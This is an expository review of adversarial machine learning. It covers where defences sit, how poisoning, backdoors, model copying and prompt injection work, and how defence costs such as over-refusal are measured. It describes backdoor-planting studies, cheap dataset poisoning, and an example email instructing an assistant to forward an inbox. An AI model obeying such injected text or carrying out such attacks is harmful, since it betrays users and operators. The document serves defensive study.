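# The costs of defending machine-learning systems: accuracy, user experience, and defences inside or around the model

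## What is defended, and where a defence can sit

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, face-recognition checks and chatbots, are software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. They all make mistakes without being attacked, but the field deals with mistakes that someone deliberately tries to cause.

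Such attacks predate the systems they now mostly target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks that alter inputs back to work in 1988, and to 2004, when researchers showed that they could fool spam filters. The first known attack on training data followed in 2006. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

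Defences have multiplied too, and they have drawbacks. A filter that stops attackers may also block honest customers. A model hardened against tampering may do worse on ordinary inputs, and a cap on queries slows down paying users. Who is affected depends a good deal on where in the system the defence sits.

### The model and the system around it

In the narrow sense, the model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, and an architecture that determines how they combine. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training examples. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model is a file used to calculate an answer from each input.

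Nobody uses the model file on its own. A data pipeline collects, labels and cleans the examples. An interface, such as a web page or a programming interface that other software calls, takes inputs and returns answers. Accounts control who may use the model and how much. A language model may also have tools, which are other programs it can use to search the web, run code or send an email. People are often involved too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the pages it is unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that somebody had altered to get past the detector. An evaluation of the classifier alone would not show what the analysts did with those pages.

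The line between model and system can move over time. Some services train their models on user feedback, so what users submit through the interface can later change the model's weights.

### The attacks

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, usually in a way that wouldn't stop a person from recognising it. The standard example is a stop sign with stickers on it, which an image classifier reports as a speed limit sign although a driver still sees a stop sign. Most demonstrations come from research settings, but people have also tried to fool systems in public use. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check unemployment benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. This figure does not show how many attempts succeeded.

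*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the examples the model learns from. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in the hope of corrupting its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Some poisoning aims to make the model worse overall. Other poisoning plants a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve systems that kept learning after release, which are the easiest for an outsider to poison.

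An attacker may also want to *copy* something through the model's answers. A firm could put many questions to a competitor's paid service and train its own model on the replies. The copy only needs to do about as well on the same task. The target can also be the training data. If a model learned from the records of patients with a rare disease, just finding out that a certain person's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. Copying a model is often a step towards an evasion attack, because an attacker with a good copy can take their time preparing the attack on it.

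*Misuse* requests came with generative models, which produce text or images instead of labels. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but some users look for a version of the request that gets past the refusal. For example, someone who wants a convincing scam letter may keep trying until the chatbot writes one. The model then competently does what its developer meant it not to do, which is not an error in the ordinary sense.

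In *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the material. For example, a user might ask an assistant program to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. The sender does not need an account with the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that a user types in directly. From here on, prompt injection means only the indirect form, and the direct form counts as misuse.

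Where a defence can sit depends on where the attack arrives. Poisoning works through the data pipeline, evasion and misuse through the interface, copying through the model's answers, and prompt injection through any document the model processes.

### Integrated and operational defences

Developers build an *integrated defence* into the model by changing its training data, training objective, architecture or weights. They or others add an *operational defence* around the model, in the data pipeline, the service or the surrounding software, without changing the model's weights.

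Adversarial training is a familiar example of an integrated defence. Developers generate altered inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them so that it learns to get them right. A familiar example of an operational defence is a filter that screens each input before the model processes it. The table shows where these two defences and a few others sit in the system.

| Part of the system | Attack that arrives or bites there | Example of a defence | Kind |
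|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | Discarding suspect records before training | Integrated |
| Weights | Evasion | Adversarial training | Integrated |
| Weights | Misuse | Training a language model to refuse | Integrated |
| Interface, inputs | Evasion, misuse, prompt injection | A filter that screens inputs | Operational |
| Interface, answers | Copying | Returning a label without a confidence score | Operational |
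| Accounts | Copying | A cap on queries per customer | Operational |
| Tools | Prompt injection | A person's approval before an email goes out | Operational |

A company that rents a model through someone else's interface can quickly add a filter, but it generally cannot retrain the weights. If a thief steals the weights, the integrated defences come with them, though the thief may then try to train them away. The filters and query caps remain on the owner's servers and do not protect the stolen copy.

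### An unsettled vocabulary

There are no standard terms for integrated and operational defences. The nearest thing to an official division comes from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) separates "model enhancement" mitigations, which modify the model, from "model-agnostic" ones, which do not. Modifying the model here means changing its internals, such as the parameters, the number of neurons or the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Adversarial training counts as model enhancement, while combining a model with several others, each left unchanged, counts as model-agnostic. This is very nearly the division between integrated and operational defences. ETSI used the same definitions in an earlier edition (2021).

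ETSI says the division is meant to show whether an operator has to modify the running model. Both editions state that where nobody can update a deployed model, only model-enhancement measures are possible. This appears to be a slip, since the sense plainly requires the reverse.

The detailed classification in the 2021 edition does not always follow the definition either. ETSI lists robustness tests under model enhancement, though it acknowledges that testing does not change the model. It also lists image compression there, as a kind of data preparation, but puts reducing an image's colour depth under model-agnostic measures. Both can be applied to an input image without changing the model. Protecting the supply of training data appears in both categories, once as a defence against poisoning and once as a defence against backdoors.

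That last case is hard to classify because work on data happens outside the model but can change what the model learns. Under the definitions above, the classification depends on what the measure does to the training examples. Access controls on a database are operational, because they keep the attacker out and leave the model as training on untampered data would have made it. A procedure that throws out suspicious records is integrated, because it changes what the model learns from, including when it throws out good records by mistake.

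Brink, van Stijn and colleagues use a different scheme in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They sort defences by the phase of the model's life in which they apply: preparation, training, operational, input, output and improvement. Their "operational phase" is narrower than operational defence as defined here, which includes defences in their operational, input and output phases. Their operational phase covers monitors and additional models that work alongside the main one, while cleaning inputs belongs to the input phase and withholding details from answers belongs to the output phase. They blame the field's range of terminology on researchers often presenting small changes to existing methods as breakthroughs.

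Neither scheme was designed for chatbots. Brink and colleagues cover only predictive models, which classify or forecast. The main table of ETSI's 2024 edition covers poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and data extraction, but has no row for misuse or prompt injection. Classifying defences only by whether the weights change also works well for language models, which is a good reason to prefer that test.

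### Two hard cases

Some detectors work on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way from input to answer. A small second classifier can learn to tell from these numbers whether an input is an attack. In one sense this defence is inside the model, because it needs access that a customer of a hosted model does not normally have, and its makers may have to refit it when the model changes. But the defence is operational, because it leaves the weights unchanged, and if the operator switches it off, the model answers as it did before the detector was added.

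ETSI reaches the same result in the 2021 edition. Its list of model-agnostic defences includes one detector built on statistics from a network's inner layers and another that needs the values just before the final layer. The placement seems right, but the name is unfortunate, because a detector fitted to one network's layers depends on that network.

Some defences that read activations are integrated rather than operational. In activation clustering, developers run the *training* examples through the network, group them by the activations they produce, remove the group that looks poisoned and retrain. Retraining changes the model's weights, so this is an integrated defence, and ETSI classes it as model enhancement. Detection can also be integrated. Developers can add one extra label to a classifier, meaning roughly "somebody has tampered with this", and train the classifier to use it, so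 that its own weights do the job of a separate detector.

The other defence that is hard to place is a wrapper that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. Its best-known form, randomised smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues describe smoothing as a method that "transforms any classifier", which suggests that it sits around the model. ETSI, in the 2021 edition, classes it as model enhancement because, in its description, the developers first train the model on examples with added noise.

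The vote over noisy copies is operational and the training on noise is integrated, so a developer who does both has combined two defences under one name. The vote can also work without that training. Vassilev and colleagues mention a fully operational version that pairs a standard classifier with a separate, already trained model that removes noise.

This section uses the weights to decide whether a defence changes the model, and the vote leaves them unchanged. Anyone who holds the weights file can check this by comparing it before and after the defence is added. The criterion is cruder than defining "the model" as whatever turns a user's input into an answer. Under that definition the vote does change the model, since customers and attackers deal only with the wrapped system, its answers can differ from the bare model's even on ordinary inputs, and the guarantee holds only for the wrapped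 system. But an input filter would then change the model too, as would nearly everything else in the operational rows of the table, so few defences would count as leaving the model unchanged.

### What a defence buys

Wherever it sits, a defence reduces successful attacks but causes some loss to honest users or to the operator. For evasion attacks, Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent. They add that adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, because developers must keep generating new attack examples while they train the model.

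In its 2021 edition, ETSI says that techniques for hardening a model require more resources for training but maintain its accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues disagree about adversarial training, which they say usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and only measurements can settle the question.

Operational defences don't change the accuracy of the model itself, but they have other drawbacks. Some of the detectors that ETSI surveys must run the model several times for every input, and the operator pays for each run. Other measures seem to have few drawbacks. Brink and colleagues point out that most users don't need the confidence scores that help an attacker copy a model, so withholding them does little harm.

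The amount of protection a system needs also varies. Brink and colleagues hold that perfect defences are impossible, and that the aim should be to make an attack difficult or expensive enough to deter the expected attacker. By that standard, a defence that a determined expert can break may still be worth having for a spam filter if it is cheap and annoys few people, but it would not be worth having on a system that steers a car, however cheap it was.

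## How adversaries come to control the data and the service interface

An attacker first needs some access to a system or control over part of it. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have. The table shows each capability and the people who could have it without breaking into anything.

| Capability | What it allows | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
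| Control of training data | Adding or changing some of the examples | Anyone whose pages, messages or feedback the developer collects |
| Control of the model | Changing the weights | A supplier of the model, or a participant in shared training |
| Control of test data | Changing the inputs that the finished model receives | Anyone who writes an input |
| Control of source code | Changing the software that trains or runs the model | A contributor to a library that the developer uses |
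| Limit on labels | Supplying examples without choosing their labels | Anyone whose examples the developer labels |
| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the answers | Any customer |

An attacker can control test data and get query access through ordinary use of the product. Anyone who can fill in a form or upload a file controls some of the inputs, and also has query access if the service returns an answer. If the service retrains on what its users submit, they also control some of its training data. The limit on labels differs from the other items in the list because it restricts the attacker.

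To control the model or its source code, an adversary usually needs a position in the developer's supply chain. The exception is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful update.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture, and researchers assume such an attacker to test the worst case. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the interface that everyone else uses, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical.

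### Inputs that the attacker writes

Spammers write the spam that a filter has to catch, and they can change it when it stops getting through. In many other uses of machine learning, the inputs do not depend on the model. A patient's scan, for example, looks the same whatever software reads it. But fraud and malware detection have the same difficulty as spam filtering. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

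*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Existing methods could handle data that drift over time, but they did not allow for drift in response to the classifier itself.

In this game, the classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and it loses more by blocking an honest message than by letting spam through. The adversary gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and incurs a penalty for every change it makes to the message. Its best strategy is to find the set of changes that would get the message past the filter with the smallest total penalty, and to make them only if that penalty is less than the gain. In the experiments, the gain was 20 and the penalty for adding a word was 1, so a spammer could add about 20 words before the penalty cancelled out the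 gain.

The classifier then allows for this strategy. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which spam messages the adversary would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every message x that the adversary would send as x′.

A message that looks harmless can now count as spam if it is the natural disguise for a lot of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. They started with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter of the time that weighs the evidence from each word separately. It missed 94 spam messages when they were undisguised and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add words. The filter that allowed for the spammer's strategy missed 93 when words could be added. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed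 408 and the new one 164.

The new filter also blocked no honest mail in the word-adding test, where the ordinary filter had blocked two messages. This improvement depends on the assumption that spammers disguise every message they can. If they do, a message that looks like obvious spam but would have been easy to disguise is probably honest. A spammer who sent such a message without disguising it would therefore get past the new filter.

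The game also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The contest may not settle down, either. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the word-adding game over several rounds, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. The words that helped the spammer became less useful as the filter learned them, then became useful again after the spammer stopped using them.

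Prompt injection lets many more people write part of a model's input. A language-model agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, may read any page on the web, so an attacker doesn't have to send anyone a message, as a spammer does. Some defences therefore restrict what an agent can do after it reads a stranger's text.

### Training data that anyone can edit or buy

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer could not tamper with the filter's training data. That assumption is hard to justify for a dataset gathered from the open web.

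Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright make it difficult to distribute the images themselves, so each developer downloads them separately. Some of the domains expire in the meantime because their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later downloaders receive from it.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. These datasets contain about 400 million and 750 million images, so 0.01% of LAION-400M is roughly 40,000 images.

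They also checked whether anyone still downloaded such datasets. They bought a few lapsed addresses from each of ten datasets, returned error messages instead of images and recorded the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To estimate the harm, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted. Attempts to have a chosen image classed as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

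Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched two datasets for addresses that had changed hands and now served different images. The only suspicious one belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Text that anyone can edit has a similar weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the public record of edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They expected editing limits and account bans to keep the real figure lower. Most other language editions they examined were easier to poison.

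### How little poisoned data is enough

The danger of a 0.01% share depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

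The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that text, a figure from earlier work, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

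The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team tried other effects. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted in existing chat models through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

These results undercut much of the protection that a dataset's size seemed to offer, but they do not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. The harmful compliance came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors rather than the open web. Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of poisoning such data is less well studied. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest commercial models probably have well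 above 13 billion weights, so applying the constant number to them is an extrapolation.

### Checking where data came from

A developer can at least check that an image is still the one originally listed. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file changes the code. The maintainer of the dataset publishes a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues describe this as perfect protection against an attacker who swaps images after the maintainer has listed them.

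Honest website owners also change their files. Shrinking an image, cropping it or saving it in another format alters its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, about 62% of those still online, although the search for attackers in this dataset had found only an advertiser.

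A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so checking images with one would keep most of the resized images. But an attacker can prepare a poisoned image whose code still matches, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include image hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such hashes.

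A maintainer can also digitally sign the list of hashes so that downloaders can tell if somebody has replaced the list itself. Signing takes little effort, but it only establishes who issued the list. If an image was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it, its hash will still match and the signature will still be valid.

Carlini and colleagues suggested protecting Wikipedia snapshots by taking articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of articles from an attacker who makes a single edit to each. Another option is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Extending the correction window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would come out a day late, but that seems a small drawback compared with losing more than half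 a dataset. This method needs moderators who can recognise a bad edit, and a general crawl of the web has neither moderators nor a trusted original to compare against.

### Repeated trials through an account

A customer can send an input, look at the answer and try again. Lowd and Meek studied how much an attacker could learn about a classifier this way. They developed efficient methods for learning enough about simple filters to evade them, and showed that the methods worked on real spam data.

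Attackers can use skill in place of elaborate methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the winners may simply have spent more time thinking between queries, which a query count doesn't measure.

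Published success rates may also overstate what a customer can do to a commercial service. Research papers have reported attacks that use fewer than 1,000 queries and succeed against image classifiers more than 95% of the time. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks were less effective in tests on real cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier evaluations.

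Copying a model takes far more queries than evading one. Anthropic claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers routinely use this kind of copying, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic says these exchanges broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

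By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of the access came through resellers that ran large pools of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller allegedly had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

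These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, based on its own records, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also attributes them to Anthropic. It is still easy to believe that this kind of distillation is hard to stop. A single request looks like ordinary work, and 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each. A cap on each account low enough to prevent this would also restrict busy customers.

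### What holds attackers back

Attackers can change their inputs only in ways that still serve the attack. Malware has to run, and a phishing page has to convince a person. Dalvi and colleagues likewise point out that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

Some systems are also hard for attackers to reach. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns detectors that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders cannot see inside these detectors, which are not designed to answer their queries. The measurements the detectors use also depend on one another, so it is harder for an attacker to change one alone.

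A paid service charges attackers for their queries and keeps records of them. Anthropic says it traced accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and used details attached to the requests to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If so, the records helped Anthropic identify who was copying its model, but only after they had obtained a great many answers.

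Real attackers may not use the techniques that researchers worry about most. Much of the research assumes an attacker who computes gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would alter the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any of the incidents involved gradients. They acknowledged that this does not prove such attacks never happen. A public database would miss an attack that nobody noticed.

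Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, the source of the altered pages described in the previous section. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same work as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, and describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector. This overstates what the data show, because the detector was uncertain about these pages and human experts had to review them. The disagreement is partly about what "adversarial" means. If it covers any deliberate change that confuses a detector, attackers certainly use adversarial techniques. There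 is much less evidence that they use mathematical optimisation to find the changes.

*A No-Defense Defense* still reported no concrete evidence in 2026 that attackers use gradients in real intrusions, but it relied on Apruzzese and colleagues rather than making a new search. The safest conclusion is that low-effort methods often work well enough, so attackers have little reason to put more effort into better ones. That could change if defences made the low-effort methods fail.

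### What the defender alone controls

An outsider may write the inputs and some of the training data, but the defender decides how to train the model, which records to keep and when to retrain. The defender also decides who gets an account and what proof of identity to ask for. Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, the kinds fraudsters most often exploited.

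Defenders can also use timing to their advantage. Wikipedia can change the order of its snapshots without notice, and a service can delay its response to a suspicious input. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers, some of which use no machine learning. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the system does not react instantly and its decision draws on several layers, a spammer gets much less feedback than the customer of a service that answers every query.

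Finally, the defender chooses what to do with a prediction. A filter can delete a message, move it to a spam folder or pass it to a person, and it can require more or less certainty before doing so. Dalvi and colleagues raised their ordinary filter's penalty for blocking an honest message from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam message. The filter then blocked one honest message instead of two, but let through 165 undisguised spam messages instead of 94.

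## How the cost of a defence is measured

Dalvi and colleagues could judge their spam filter by counting the legitimate messages it blocked and the spam it let through. Most defences are harder to assess because they can make the model less accurate, inconvenience legitimate users or cost the operator money, and each of these effects needs its own measurement.

### The measures

| Who or what bears the cost | Measure | How to obtain it |
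|---|---|---|
| The model's quality | Clean accuracy | Run the model with and without the defence on the same labelled, unattacked examples |
| The model's quality | Benign utility | Give the whole system ordinary tasks and count the ones it completes |
| Users | False positive rate | Send harmless inputs through the defence and count the blocks |
| Users | Over-refusal | Send harmless requests and judge whether the answers are real answers |
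| Users | Delay | Time each request until the user has the finished answer |
| Users | Extra steps | Count the confirmations, identity checks and repeated attempts per task |
| The operator | Training | Compare the computing time of a defended and an ordinary training run |
| The operator | Computing per request | Log every call to a model, and whether the defence or the main task needed it |
| The operator | Human review | Multiply the number of alerts by the time an analyst spends on each |

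Operators of language models usually measure computing in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

Clean accuracy suits a classifier, where each input has one right answer. It is less useful for an agent, which may need many steps to finish a task and can fail at any of them. If a detector wrongly stops 5% of harmless steps, a ten-step task runs without interruption only 60% of the time. Benign utility reflects this loss. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an example from AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, in which one detector's false positives cut the agent's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%.

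Measuring over-refusal takes some judgement, because a model may answer part of a question and decline the rest. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares defences against misuse, counts a partial refusal as a refusal. It also counts a block by a filter as over-refusal, although the model itself did not refuse. That seems fair, since the user gets no answer either way.

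Delays add up when defences have to run one after another. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The input filter has to finish before the agent starts, and the output filter has to finish before the customer gets the answer, so the customer waits for both.

The operator pays the cost of training again whenever the model needs retraining, which may be every few months. Averages can also hide worse results for some people. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a model optimised for robustness may treat groups of people less fairly.

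### Costs with no attacker present

Nearly everything that a defence processes is harmless, so researchers can measure its cost without any attacks. Bhowmik measured the cost of defending an agent's memory this way. Some agents store notes from earlier conversations and look them up later, and an attacker who gets a false note into the store can influence answers long afterwards.

Bhowmik tested four defences. *Sanitisation* blocks any message that contains a stock phrase from known attacks. *Provenance checking* blocks messages that did not come from the user. *Anomaly detection* uses a language model to check whether each message looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. When the agent later looks up notes to answer a question, the *reranker* uses the model to check whether each note should be trusted.

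Bhowmik tested the agent with 255 questions about the first 150 messages of five long conversations from a public dataset. For 55 of the questions, the right response was to say that the conversation did not contain the answer. The agent ran with no defence, with each of the four defences alone and with all four together, while the model, memory software, prompts and grading stayed the same. Each setup ran three times because even identical settings gave slightly different results.

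The study uses three measures:

- Accuracy change = the share of questions answered correctly with the defence, minus the share without it, averaged over the conversations
- Token overhead = tokens used by the defence ÷ tokens used by the undefended agent
- False quarantine rate = messages or notes withheld ÷ messages or notes judged

| Defence | Accuracy change (points) | Token overhead | False quarantine rate |
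|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of notes |

The accuracy figures cover the 200 questions that had an answer. No defence caused a detectable loss, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The zeros for provenance checking mean very little, because the dataset does not record where messages came from. The defence therefore treated them all as the user's and had nothing to block.

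The gain of 4.7 points is no better evidence. Anomaly detection blocked the same three messages in every run, and each block changed the notes the agent stored afterwards. Bhowmik does not count the gain as a benefit, because chance differences between stores had effects of a similar size. Accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points under provenance checking, even though it had blocked nothing.

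Accuracy also failed to reflect most of the reranker's effects. The reranker withheld at least one note on 14.9% of the questions. An outside annotator, who didn't know how the agent had answered, examined 50 of the withheld notes and was unsure about four. Bhowmik decided those four and judged that withholding was justified for two, the only justified cases in the sample. Of the other 48 notes, 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases. A user who asked different questions might have got more wrong answers.

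An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agent with the reranker ran on a different model from the undefended agent. When Bhowmik changed the model without adding the reranker, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the reported drop. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from chance. The same mistake could easily affect other comparisons, since a defence is often introduced with a new model or prompt.

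Bhowmik did not test whether any of these defences stop attacks. They were simple versions of published ideas, and stronger versions might cost more or less.

### What a benchmark misses

Benchmarks for over-refusal are deliberately difficult. XSTest, which Mia and colleagues used, includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Ordinary users rarely write like that. *PGuard* (2026) reports results for the same family of filters on both kinds of text. On two over-refusal benchmarks, the filters wrongly blocked about 6% to 15% of harmless queries, depending on the version. They blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text from real use and at most 0.6% of real queries with images. Benchmarks can help an operator choose between filters, but they poorly predict how many customers a filter will block.

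Test traffic can also be too easy. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops users of a web application from accessing data they have no right to. The guard blocked no harmless actions in a handwritten set, a replayed session or a session run through an automated browser. But the browser session used parts of the application that were missing from the synthetic test data, and a stricter guard might have blocked legitimate activity there.

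A detector can raise more false alarms when the system around it changes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of an agent's actions and flag sessions in which prompt injection seems to have redirected it. One detector flagged 19% of harmless sessions when the agent used familiar tools, and 66% when the researchers hid the tools' names, as if every tool were new. An operator who adds tools to an agent could therefore see more false alarms even if its users and attackers stay the same.

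Another of their detectors read the full text of each session. It was almost perfect on the benchmark that supplied its training data, but did no better than guessing on a second benchmark. It had learned wording that came from how the first benchmark's makers generated their examples.

Uber uses a *shadow mode*, in which the filter processes real requests and records its decisions but blocks nothing. Pal and colleagues use the records to find legitimate requests that nobody anticipated when writing the filter's rules. This is about the safest way to measure a false positive rate on live traffic. Someone still has to decide which flagged requests were harmless, and shadow mode can't show whether a blocked customer would have rephrased the request or given up.

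### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95 of the hostile requests but also blocks about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 honest ones. Of its roughly 10,095 blocks a day, 95 are correct, or 0.94%.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are hostile, T the share of hostile requests that the filter catches and F its false positive rate, then

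share of blocks that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

This share is also called precision. When attacks are rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. If the filter in the example caught all 100 hostile requests, precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 1.9%.

Overlooking this effect is called the *base-rate fallacy*, and it is an old problem in computer security. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with the point that even a 1% false positive rate produces thousands of false alarms a day on a network with realistic traffic.

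How much the 10,000 blocks matter depends on what happens after a request is blocked. If the user only has to confirm the request, one request in a thousand takes a few seconds longer. If an analyst spends two minutes reviewing each block, the operator needs more than 330 hours of work a day to find 95 attacks.

Small tests cannot rule out a false positive rate that would cause many wrongful blocks in a heavily used system. *BACGUARD*'s guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests in one test, but the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate was still 0.22%. At 10 million requests a day, that would allow up to 22,000 wrongful blocks.

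Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect for hijacked agents. The detector that flagged 19% of harmless sessions caught 77% of the attacks, and it scored a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one 88% of the time. If half of the sessions were attacks, 80% of its alerts would be correct, but that would fall to 7.6% if only 2% were attacks. At the 2% rate, an analyst would have to review about 200 alerts in every 1,000 sessions to find 15 of the 20 hijacked ones.

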